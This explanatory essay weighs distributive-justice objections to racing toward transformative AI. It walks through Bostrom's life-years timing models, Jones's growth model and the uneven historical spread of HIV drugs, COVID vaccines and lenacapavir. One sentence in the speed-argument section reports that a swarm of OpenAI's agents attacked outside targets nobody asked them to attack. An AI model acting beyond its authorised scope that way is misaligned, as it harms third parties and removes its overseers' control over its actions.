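# Distributive justice objections to racing toward transformative AI

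## What is the argument for speed, and why might it be unfair?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and science about as much as the industrial revolution did. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at almost everything. Companies and states are competing to build such systems. Some people want them to go fast because AI might cure diseases and slow ageing in time to help people now living. Others fear that AI might kill everyone, and they object partly because it seems unfair to put everyone in danger when the longer lives may go to only a few. That objection belongs to distributive justice, the branch of moral and political philosophy that deals with how benefits and burdens ought to be divided among people.

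### The speed argument

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at about 170,000 a day, or some 62 million a year. The argument for speed is that sufficiently capable AI might cure most of those diseases and perhaps reverse ageing. If so, people whom the new medicine would have saved will die in each year of delay, and anyone who wants to go slower has to weigh those deaths against the benefits of delay.

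The argument for speed doesn't require AI to be safe. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding on bypass surgery. The operation may kill the patient. Without it, the patient has perhaps a few months to live, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. If the surgery works, the patient gains many years in better health. In this comparison, everyone alive already has the fatal condition. So launching the AI may raise a person's life expectancy even if the probability that it kills everyone alive (the catastrophe risk, or x) is well above zero. In Bostrom's model, x can be very far above zero.

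The argument is older than today's AI companies. Bostrom (2003) reached it in *Astronomical Waste* through a calculation about settling space. His main conclusion favoured safety, because he counted everyone who might ever live. But he added that someone who cares about existing people in particular should put weight on speed, since a cure for ageing can't help those who die before it arrives. They must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

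Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known description of what AI might do for medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that can order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment. He listed five areas in which it could most improve human life, with biology and physical health first. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, sums up the central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. Amodei's essay describes how large the benefits could be, but it hardly calls for haste. He explained that he usually talked about risks partly because market forces would probably bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks.

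The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did call for haste in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. It equates failing to invent a cure with killing, which most moral views reject, and it leaves out the lives that a delay might save by making the launch safer.

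Matthew Barnett, another advocate of acceleration, does count those lives. He bases his case on people alive today because he thinks nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. He favours speed because he also thinks the risk is very low and delay would barely reduce it. Much of his disagreement with cautious people is therefore about facts. Someone who shared his moral outlook but thought a year of safety work would cut the risk by ten points would support the delay.

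By late 2026, the medical promise of AI had more support than the call for haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he writes that "we must slow the pace" because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably.

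The older form of the argument persists. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

### The objection

In the surgery comparison, the patient who risks death is also the one who could live longer, and that patient consents to the operation. Developing transformative AI puts eight billion people at risk. Few of them have consented, and some may never receive the benefits even if it goes well.

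Bostrom recognises part of this. He remarks that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might profit disproportionately, but he leaves these questions outside the scope of his paper. He does consider who gains from an earlier date, and concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI sooner than comfortable people do. On that view, concern for the badly off is a reason for speed, so both sides can appeal to fairness.

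The objection runs as follows.

1. If transformative AI goes well, its life-extending benefits will reach some people first, and may reach only them.
2. If it goes badly, it may kill everyone, including those who would never have received the benefits.
3. Most of the people at risk have not agreed to bear it.
4. So the gains do not justify the risk.

The claim about access depends partly on evidence about who would get the longer lives, and how soon. It also requires calculating how much unequal or late access would change the case for an early launch. Andreessen argues that new technology lowers prices until everyone can buy it, and he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Even if the other 98% goes to society, that figure does not show which people get it, or whether they are still alive when it reaches them. A slower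 pace or a binding promise to share the benefits might do more to secure wide access, and if either worked, the claim about access would lose much of its force.

The premise that everyone bears the risk looks like the safest one, since extinction by definition spares nobody. People dispute how large the risk is. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, while Barnett thinks it is very low. Another question is who bears the most risk, because a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old do not lose the same thing.

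The facts about consent are fairly plain, but whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it is a difficult moral question. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, asks the narrower question of who should set the pace of AI. He points out that Amodei, who offers a plan for that pace, leads the company that is currently winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei writes that society must have a say, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

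The three premises don't establish the conclusion on their own, because someone can accept that the benefits would be unequal, that everyone would bear the risk and that consent is absent, and still think the gains are large enough to justify speed. To answer this, the objector needs a principle for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Four disputes bear on that principle: whether priority for the worst off favours speed or caution, whether it matters that many people already get enough years of life, whether very large gains for some can outweigh deaths among others, and how to weigh the claims of the old, the young and the unborn.

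### Three choices that people run together

"Should we speed up AI?" can mean at least three things. The choice may be between building transformative AI and never building it, between getting it sooner and getting it later if someone is going to build it anyway, or between racing and an agreed pace. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible in competition with other firms or states, and limiting caution for fear of falling behind.

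Objecting to a race to build AI is different from objecting to building it at all. Suppose two firms are about to finish equally dangerous systems, and each skips its last six months of safety tests for fear that the other will launch first. A critic who objects that the public is running an extra risk for the sake of one firm's lead is objecting to the race, and may even want the AI soon. This objection no longer applies if both firms agree to run the tests, even though they still build the AI and launch it six months later. Someone who thinks that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent objects to building the AI at all, so the agreement does not meet their objection.

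The speed argument also applies differently to each choice. If nobody ever builds the AI, everyone loses whatever it would have done for them. Delaying launch by six months for testing would mean at most about 31 million deaths that the AI could have prevented, and the toll would be that high only if its medicine would have reached every dying person on launch day. The daily deaths are a reason to race only to the extent that racing makes a successful launch happen sooner. It may not, because rivals can race for decades if the engineering is hard, and partners can launch quickly if both their systems pass testing.

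In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation to govern its pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

A decision to delay transformative AI could become a permanent stop, and people disagree about how likely that is. Wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment, which would fall away during a pause and be hard to restart, so a pause probably means an "AI winter", a long slump in the field. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so good. The disagreement matters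 because a permanent stop would deny everyone now alive the chance of a longer life, while a delay of a few years would deny it only to those who die in that time.

### Some terms from moral philosophy

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This differs from the point that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Bostrom imagines a rich person who needs cash for a taxi home and would benefit from the money as much as a poor person would. A prioritarian still thinks it better that the poor person gets it. One simple way to model this is to add up the square roots of everyone's well-being. Raising one person from 10 to 20 then adds about 1.3 to the total, while raising another from 90 to 100 adds only about 0.5.

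Sufficientarians think it matters most that everyone has enough, and they give little or no weight to gains above that level. If a school had one spare teacher, both prioritarians and sufficientarians would send the teacher to the children who cannot yet read. Once every child reads well enough, a sufficientarian has little or no reason to care which class gets the teacher next, while a prioritarian still prefers the weaker readers.

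Aggregation means adding up different people's gains and losses to decide what to do. Bostrom's 2003 essay calls a way of valuing outcomes aggregative if one person's welfare counts for no less when many other people are also happy. Unlimited aggregation awkwardly implies that a doctor should let one patient die to cure a large enough number of mild headaches. Defenders of limited aggregation add up only claims of comparable weight. They would save five lives over one, and might save enough people's legs over one life, but they would not let someone die to cure any number of headaches.

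A risky choice can be judged ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how each person fares once the outcome is known. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and the doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The patients are equal ex ante, since each has a 50% chance, but unequal ex post, since one lives and the other dies.

On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which in this debate means those alive now. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, even if our choices decide whether they exist. For a couple deciding whether to have a child, the happy life the child would lead is a reason to have it only on the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view, it is no reason, because nobody misses out if they decide against it. Human extinction would be terrible for those it kills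 on both views, but only on the impersonal view does the loss of everyone who would have come after also count.

### The two-group case

These views are easier to compare in a small example, a world of two equally large groups in which everyone is 30 years old. Without AI, people in one group will die at 80 and those in the other at 60. The 20-year gap is not extreme, since life expectancy at birth in the richest and poorest countries can differ by more than 25 years. People in this world have 40 years left on average, which is also Bostrom's round figure for the actual world population.

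In this example, someone can launch a superintelligence now. With probability x it kills everyone at once, and with probability 1 − x it succeeds and brings life-extending medicine. Those who receive the medicine live for 1,400 years from the day of the launch. This figure also comes from Bostrom, and is roughly how long people would live on average if they kept the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The 1,400 years replace the years people would otherwise have had, so a recipient who is 30 at launch dies at 1,430.

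The case has two versions. In the shared version, a successful launch gives the 1,400 years to both groups. In the exclusive version, it gives them only to the group that would have reached 80 anyway, and the other group still dies at 60. The table shows how many years people have left when the choice is made.

| | Group due to die at 80 | Group due to die at 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 50 | 30 | 40 |
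| Launch fails (either version) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch succeeds, shared version | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Launch succeeds, exclusive version | 1,400 | 30 | 715 |

The case simplifies by assuming that the medicine works on the day of the launch, that nobody can wait for a safer system, and that a year of life is as good after the launch as before it. Because everyone is 30, nobody has lived longer than anyone else, and the two groups differ only in their prospects. The case does not specify the value of x.

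## How does the life-years case for an early launch work?

In his working paper, Bostrom quantifies the surgery comparison. He first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it, then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. He counts only people alive now, which many of his readers dispute, and judges a launch mainly by how many years of life those people can expect.

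### Launch now or never

The figure of 40 remaining years is life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, rounded. The figure of 1,400 years is based on a yearly death rate of about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, among healthy young adults in rich countries.

If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 more years, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average. This is more than the 40 years they would otherwise have as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Anyone who cares only about average years of life treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, so would take the gamble at any chance of success better than one in 35.

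The same calculation applies to each group in the two-group case. In the shared version, people due to die at 80 stand to lose 50 years, and their life expectancy rises if x is below 96.4%. Those due to die at 60 stand to lose only 30 years, so their limit is 97.9%.

Bostrom also gives a general condition. Let m₀ be the yearly probability of dying before the launch and m₁ the yearly probability after a success. Let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. A launch raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, when

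x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the limit is again 97%. If life after the launch were ten times as good, the limit would rise to 99.7%. The size of the medical gain matters much more. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60 remaining instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. The very high tolerance for risk therefore depends on AI largely defeating ageing.

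Bostrom, replying to readers on LessWrong, the online forum where he also posted the paper, wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The calculation shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, and it leaves out much else that matters, including how the extra years are distributed.

The calculation also counts a failed launch as zero years for everybody. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a failure, in which case the tolerable risk could be higher. One commenter raised the possibility that a failure could be worse than death, for example if the people who control the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the tolerable risk would drop from 97% to 49%.

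### When to launch

People can also wait. If research makes AI safer each year, waiting lowers the risk, but some people die before the launch. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year until then, and that the catastrophe risk shrinks by a fixed fraction each year. If the launch happens t years from now, when the remaining risk is p(t), people now alive can expect this many more years:

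E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t))

The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that they are still alive at the launch and by the chance that the launch succeeds.

The best moment to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as much as it gains. That happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

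where r is the rate at which the risk falls. For a fall of 10% a year, r is about 0.105, because the formula treats the fall as continuous. If the risk is already below this level, it is best to launch at once. If safety never improves, r is zero and the formula gives 97%, as in the choice between now and never.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. The formula gives 18.6%, which the risk would reach after about 9.4 years. At that point, by waiting another year, each person would lose about 28 expected years because of the one-in-40 chance of dying before the launch, and gain about 28, nearly all from a safer launch. Launching today would give each person 700 expected years, while launching after 9.4 years would give them about 910. About 21% of the people now alive would die during the wait, but the survivors' chance of coming through the launch would rise from 50% to 81%.

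Waiting longer than the best date reduces expected life-years surprisingly little. A launch after 15 years would still give people about 876 expected years, less than 4% below the maximum, and would lower the risk at launch from 18.6% to 10.3%. So even a modest reason to avoid extinction, beyond the years that living people would lose, could justify a much longer wait.

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, Bostrom finds it best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. Low initial risks rarely justify much delay. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months, and with a 5% risk that falls at the same rate, it is best to launch immediately.

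A commenter complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that lives of a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch look best in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but replied that his fuller models do not have this result. Even in his simplest timing formula, if people lived forever after a success, the best wait in the example would shorten only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the gain is very large, the best date depends almost entirely on how fast people die compared with how fast AI becomes safer. But with only 20 extra years to gain, the best wait would be 19.5 years.

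The constant death rate is a more serious weakness. If one person in 40 died each year, a population of eight billion would lose 200 million people a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, but the formula applies the same death rate every year, which exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With today's real death rate, the formula gives an optimal wait of about 20 years, until the risk had fallen to 6%. The right answer for the example is between 9 and 20 years, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

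### Discounting, better lives and caution

Counting every year equally is a strong assumption, so Bostrom adds some more realistic preferences one after another.

He begins with discounting, which means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At a rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The potential gain is then less than twice the potential loss, instead of 35 times the loss.

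He next supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier launch. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is best whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life after the launch would be.

Finally, he accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Health economists have estimated how quickly the value of extra years declines. Using a middling estimate, he raises total discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74.

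The table applies these assumptions to a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The limits in the second column follow from his formulas and apply when the only choice is to launch now or never.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
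| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Plus caution about risk | 61% | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Ordinary discounting more than halves the 97% limit. The best wait varies much less. It would be 7.7 years with weaker caution than in the last row and 9.0 years with stronger caution. But this stability depends on safety improving fairly quickly. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to launch at once with no discounting, wait 29 years with discounting alone, and wait 4.4 years with all the assumptions together. After the 4.4-year wait, the launch would still carry a 48% chance of killing everyone.

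Even with faster progress, every row ends in a launch with at least a 15% chance of killing everyone. The calculations favour delay when the risk is high, but they never make launch depend on the AI meeting the safety standards people apply to medicines or aircraft.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't progress steadily, so Bostrom separates the time before superintelligence is technically possible from any deliberate pause between that point and launch. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, restrict it and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about the first three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% or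 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

In one scenario, the system is five years away, today's risk is 50%, and the risk falls by 5% a year, to about 39% when the system exists. With all the preferences from the table, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, exactly when the rapid progress ends, and lowers the risk to about 20%. If the decision-makers could skip the first five years and have the system today, they should do so and still pause for 1.3 years. They would then launch at a risk of about 26%, accepting six more percentage points of risk to launch five years sooner.

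Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry towards the ability to build superintelligence and be ready to slow down just before using it. The advice depends on a burst of progress once researchers have access to the finished system, and he chose the size of that burst for illustration. If access taught them little, there would be less reason to hurry, and a pause at the end would achieve less.

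He also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is. He assumes its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time, so the tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. After each result, the decision-maker revises the odds and chooses whether to launch or keep working.

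In the scenario with a system five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, with a system ready today, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results allow some systems to launch early. Testing improves the model's measure of well-being in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 4%. Bostrom concludes that a rule for responding to evidence is better than any fixed date if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their plans.

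Competition makes it hard to pause or to follow the rule. The leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom puts that lead at "a small number of months", which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause in his example. So his argument for reaching superintelligence quickly does not support racing at the end.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why danger alone may not slow rival developers. In its model, several developers choose when to launch, and a catastrophe would harm all of them equally. Each expects to face that risk no matter who launches first, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice, and a larger catastrophe does not deter the race. An enforceable agreement would change this, because a developer could hold back without a rival launching instead.

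### Objections to the modelling

The number of life-years lost to delay depends on what medicine could do without superintelligence. If death rates fell sharply anyway, it would make sense to wait much longer. Bostrom tests the extreme case in which death rates fall to one in 1,400 before the launch. With a 50% risk and a system that is ready today, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if he also halves the discount rate. He adds that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now.

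A commenter pointed out that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom's reply gave no figure. He wrote that longevity medicine has advanced slowly, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is one more reason to make any pause as late as possible. He also agreed that better cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains for possible revival, would make the ideal wait longer, though he thinks the social obstacles are formidable. The missing estimate matters because the lives lost to a delay are only those that superintelligence would save and other medicine would not.

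Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that AI short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world. But his models lower everyone's death rate on the day of the launch, even though treatments discovered by a superintelligence would face at least some of the same delays. A superintelligence might need shorter trials, but somebody would still have to make the treatments and deliver them to billions of people.

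Another reader recalculated the waiting times in Bostrom's paper and found a mistake. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4. The printed figure is correct for an 80% risk, so it looks like a copying error, and nothing else in his argument depends on it.

The same reader worried that the models would imply postponing the launch forever, because a three-year delay might be best today and another three-year delay might be best next year, and so on. This does not happen in the basic version, because the risk keeps falling. In the 9.4-year example, the risk after one year is 45% and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years, so the launch date stays the same. Bostrom thinks people might still postpone the launch forever by delaying it each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. And if the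 decision-makers were never very old or very sick, each new group of them might have its own reasons to wait.

### Jones's model of growth and risk

Economists had already studied the trade-off between AI's benefits and the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a risk society should accept in return for much faster growth. In one version of his model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but may kill everyone when society adopts it. The highest acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money to people's well-being declines as they get richer. It is 4.9% under a standard assumption and 1.9% if the decline is steeper.

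Even unlimited wealth raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, society should accept a risk of up to 29%, or 26.5% with the steeper decline. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both change people's chances of staying alive.

So for both Jones and Bostrom, the case for accepting very large risks depends much more on longer lives than on greater wealth. An unequal division of the extra years could weaken that case much more than an unequal division of AI's profits, which would have little effect.

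Jones admitted that his model leaves out safety research and the option of delay. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculations do the same. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for pauses that make AI safer. In 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

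In his later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

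Spending more on safety research could let people get the medical benefits of AI sooner and at lower risk. Bostrom takes the pace of safety research as given in each scenario, but money might speed it up. If the 50% risk in the earlier example fell by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would shorten from 9.4 years to 7.3, and the risk at launch would drop from 18.6% to 9.8%.

### Who receives the extra years

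The central assumption in all of Bostrom's formulas is that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. He sets aside the question of who would gain more from AI, so the formulas have no term for the chance that a person never gets the life-extending treatment, or for the years spent waiting for it.

A LessWrong reader asked why Bostrom, in his section on distribution, still calculated a longer life for everyone, when rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves or others might receive them late. The reader imagined a world in which only the 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, even if the launch were certain to succeed.

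## Who would get the longer lives, and who would bear the risk?

Nobody can know yet who would receive a treatment for ageing, but the history of earlier medicines shows how long new treatments have taken to reach poor people and what delayed them. One extreme guess is that only billionaires would live for 1,400 years.

### HIV drugs

In 1996 doctors in rich countries began to treat HIV with combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the next year. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with HIV lived, were taking them. AIDS deaths worldwide kept rising until 2004, when 2.1 million people died, according to the United Nations AIDS programme's fact sheet *Global HIV statistics* (2026).

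The price fell long before most patients got the drugs. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, and health programmes now pay less than $45 for the standard combination. The table gives UNAIDS figures since 2010 and the share on treatment calculated from them.

| Year | People with HIV | People on treatment | Share on treatment | AIDS deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
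| 2010 | 32.5 million | 7.6 million | 23% | 1.3 million |
| 2015 | 35.9 million | 16.8 million | 47% | 940,000 |
| 2020 | 38.9 million | 26.3 million | 68% | 720,000 |
| 2025 | 41.0 million | 32.1 million | 78% | 570,000 |

So the treatment took about 20 years to reach half of the people with HIV. The early rows overstate the shortage somewhat, because until 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised doctors not to start treatment until a patient's immune system had weakened.

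Price was only one cause of the delay. South Africa's government was slow to provide the drugs, partly because President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the number of people treated there between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. They estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

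The gap in HIV treatment between adults in eastern and southern Africa and those in the richer region of western and central Europe and North America has almost closed. UNAIDS puts coverage at 85% in the African region and 80% in the richer one, with margins of error wide enough that the two may be equal. Coverage is only 56% in eastern Europe and central Asia and 53% in the Middle East and North Africa, so national income is a poor guide to who gets treated. Children in eastern and southern Africa are still much less likely to be treated, with 59% of those with HIV getting treatment, against 93% in the richer region. About 1.1% of people with HIV in eastern and southern Africa died of AIDS in 2025, compared with 0.4% in the richer region.

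Access can also shrink again. International funding for HIV programmes fell by 18% in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades. The number of people on treatment still rose by a million that year, and UNAIDS (2026) credits the affected countries with keeping treatment going.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known recent case of a medicine that scientists developed very fast and governments shared very unevenly. The first person outside a trial received one on 8 December 2020. By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

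In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated from official death counts that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. They calculated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* compares what happened in 152 countries with several more ambitious sharing scenarios. The most generous, which ignores national borders, would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths would have risen a little in some donor countries, and people there would have lived with restrictions for longer.

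*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* separates the effect of the number of doses from the effect of their timing in 20 low- and middle-income countries. If those countries had vaccinated at the daily rate of rich ones, more than half of the deaths in the period would not have happened. If they had received the same number of doses, but as early as rich countries did, they would still have avoided between 6% and 50% of deaths, depending on the country. Delay can therefore cause many deaths even when everyone eventually gets the medicine.

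The supply of vaccines mattered as well as how they were shared. *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access* (Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole, 2023) calculates that dividing the existing doses equally would not have ended the pandemic. In its model, vaccinating 60% more people would have ended the pandemic in about a year with doses divided as unequally as they were, and 32% more would have been enough if doses had been divided equally.

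These models depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but in all of them the lives lost to unequal sharing are far fewer than the 14.4 million that the vaccines saved. Advocates of speed can fairly point out that a fast vaccine with an unfair distribution did much more good than a slow, fairly distributed one would have. But superintelligence differs from vaccines in who bears the risk. Vaccinating a German first put a Malawian who waited a year for a dose in no extra danger. If a company launched a superintelligence, the Malawian would run the risk of extinction from the first day, and might wait decades for the medicine.

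### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, an injection given every six months to prevent HIV infection, shows how quickly access to a new drug can now expand. In one large trial, nobody who received it became infected, while 16 people taking a daily pill did. American regulators approved it for prevention on 18 June 2025. *Lenacapavir approved as long-acting injectable PrEP in the US* (Collins, 2025) gives the US list price as $28,218 a year. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF, 2026) cites estimates that a year's supply costs less than $40 to make.

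The manufacturer, Gilead Sciences, has licensed other companies to make generic versions for 120 low- and middle-income countries. Galvin (2025) reported a September 2025 deal to sell these generics for $40 a year from 2027, the same price as the most common daily pill. Gilead's own supplies reached Zambia in late 2025, but demand far exceeded them. By the end of March 2026, a little over 6,000 people in five African countries were using the drug, according to UNAIDS news reposted by the website Positively Positive (2026). UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive medicines of this kind.

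The first generic lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV, reached Zambia in November 2026, 17 months after the American approval, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). The Global Fund, which pays for HIV programmes in poor countries, expected deliveries in Uganda within days and in Zimbabwe early in 2027. This was faster than with the HIV combination drugs, when poor countries waited about five years for cheap copies and much longer for anybody to deliver them widely.

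People starting lenacapavir must take four tablets over the first two days, along with their first injections. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that nobody has ensured there will be enough tablets. Each patient needs them only once, so generic companies have little reason to make them. One company told the campaign that it did not intend to, and another was still months from applying for approval. Gilead replied that the licensed companies were now responsible for supply. New patients could therefore be unable to start the drug even where clinics have affordable injections.

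Gilead's licence also leaves out many middle-income countries. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru all hosted trials of the drug, but none can buy the generic version under the deal. The Access to Medicine Foundation lists China, Colombia, Algeria and Iraq among the other countries left out. More than a quarter of new HIV infections happen in places the licence does not cover, according to UNAIDS figures in Make Medicines Affordable's *No Borders, No Barriers*. The loudest critics, MSF and Make Medicines Affordable, are campaigning for lower prices, but the licence does exclude those countries. In this case the poorest countries are better placed than many somewhat richer ones, and one company's decisions matter more than national income or medical need.

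A treatment for ageing might spread faster or slower than an HIV drug. Everybody ages, so manufacturers would have a market of eight billion people, and governments that spend heavily on illness in old age would have a reason to pay. Rich countries would have less selfish reason to share it, because ageing is not infectious. A cheap pill could follow the path of HIV drugs, but a treatment that needs repeated visits to a well-equipped hospital might follow that of dialysis, which has kept people with kidney failure alive since 1960. In *Worldwide access to treatment for end-stage kidney disease* (2015), Liyanage and colleagues estimated that at least 2.3 million people a year still died because they could not get dialysis or a transplant. Dialysis requires trained staff, clean water and trips to a clinic several times a week, and this was still not possible everywhere after half a century.

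### How unequal lives are now

Lifespans are already very unequal, and unequal access to a treatment for ageing would add to that inequality. In a 2025 report on the social causes of ill health, the WHO found that people in the country with the highest life expectancy live 33 years longer on average than people in the country with the lowest.

Life expectancy can also differ widely within countries. Chetty and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States*, found that at age 40 the richest 1% of American men could expect to live almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%. For women the gap was about ten years. In England, official figures for 2018 to 2020 show that the gap between the most and least deprived tenths of neighbourhoods was nearly ten years for men and about eight for women.

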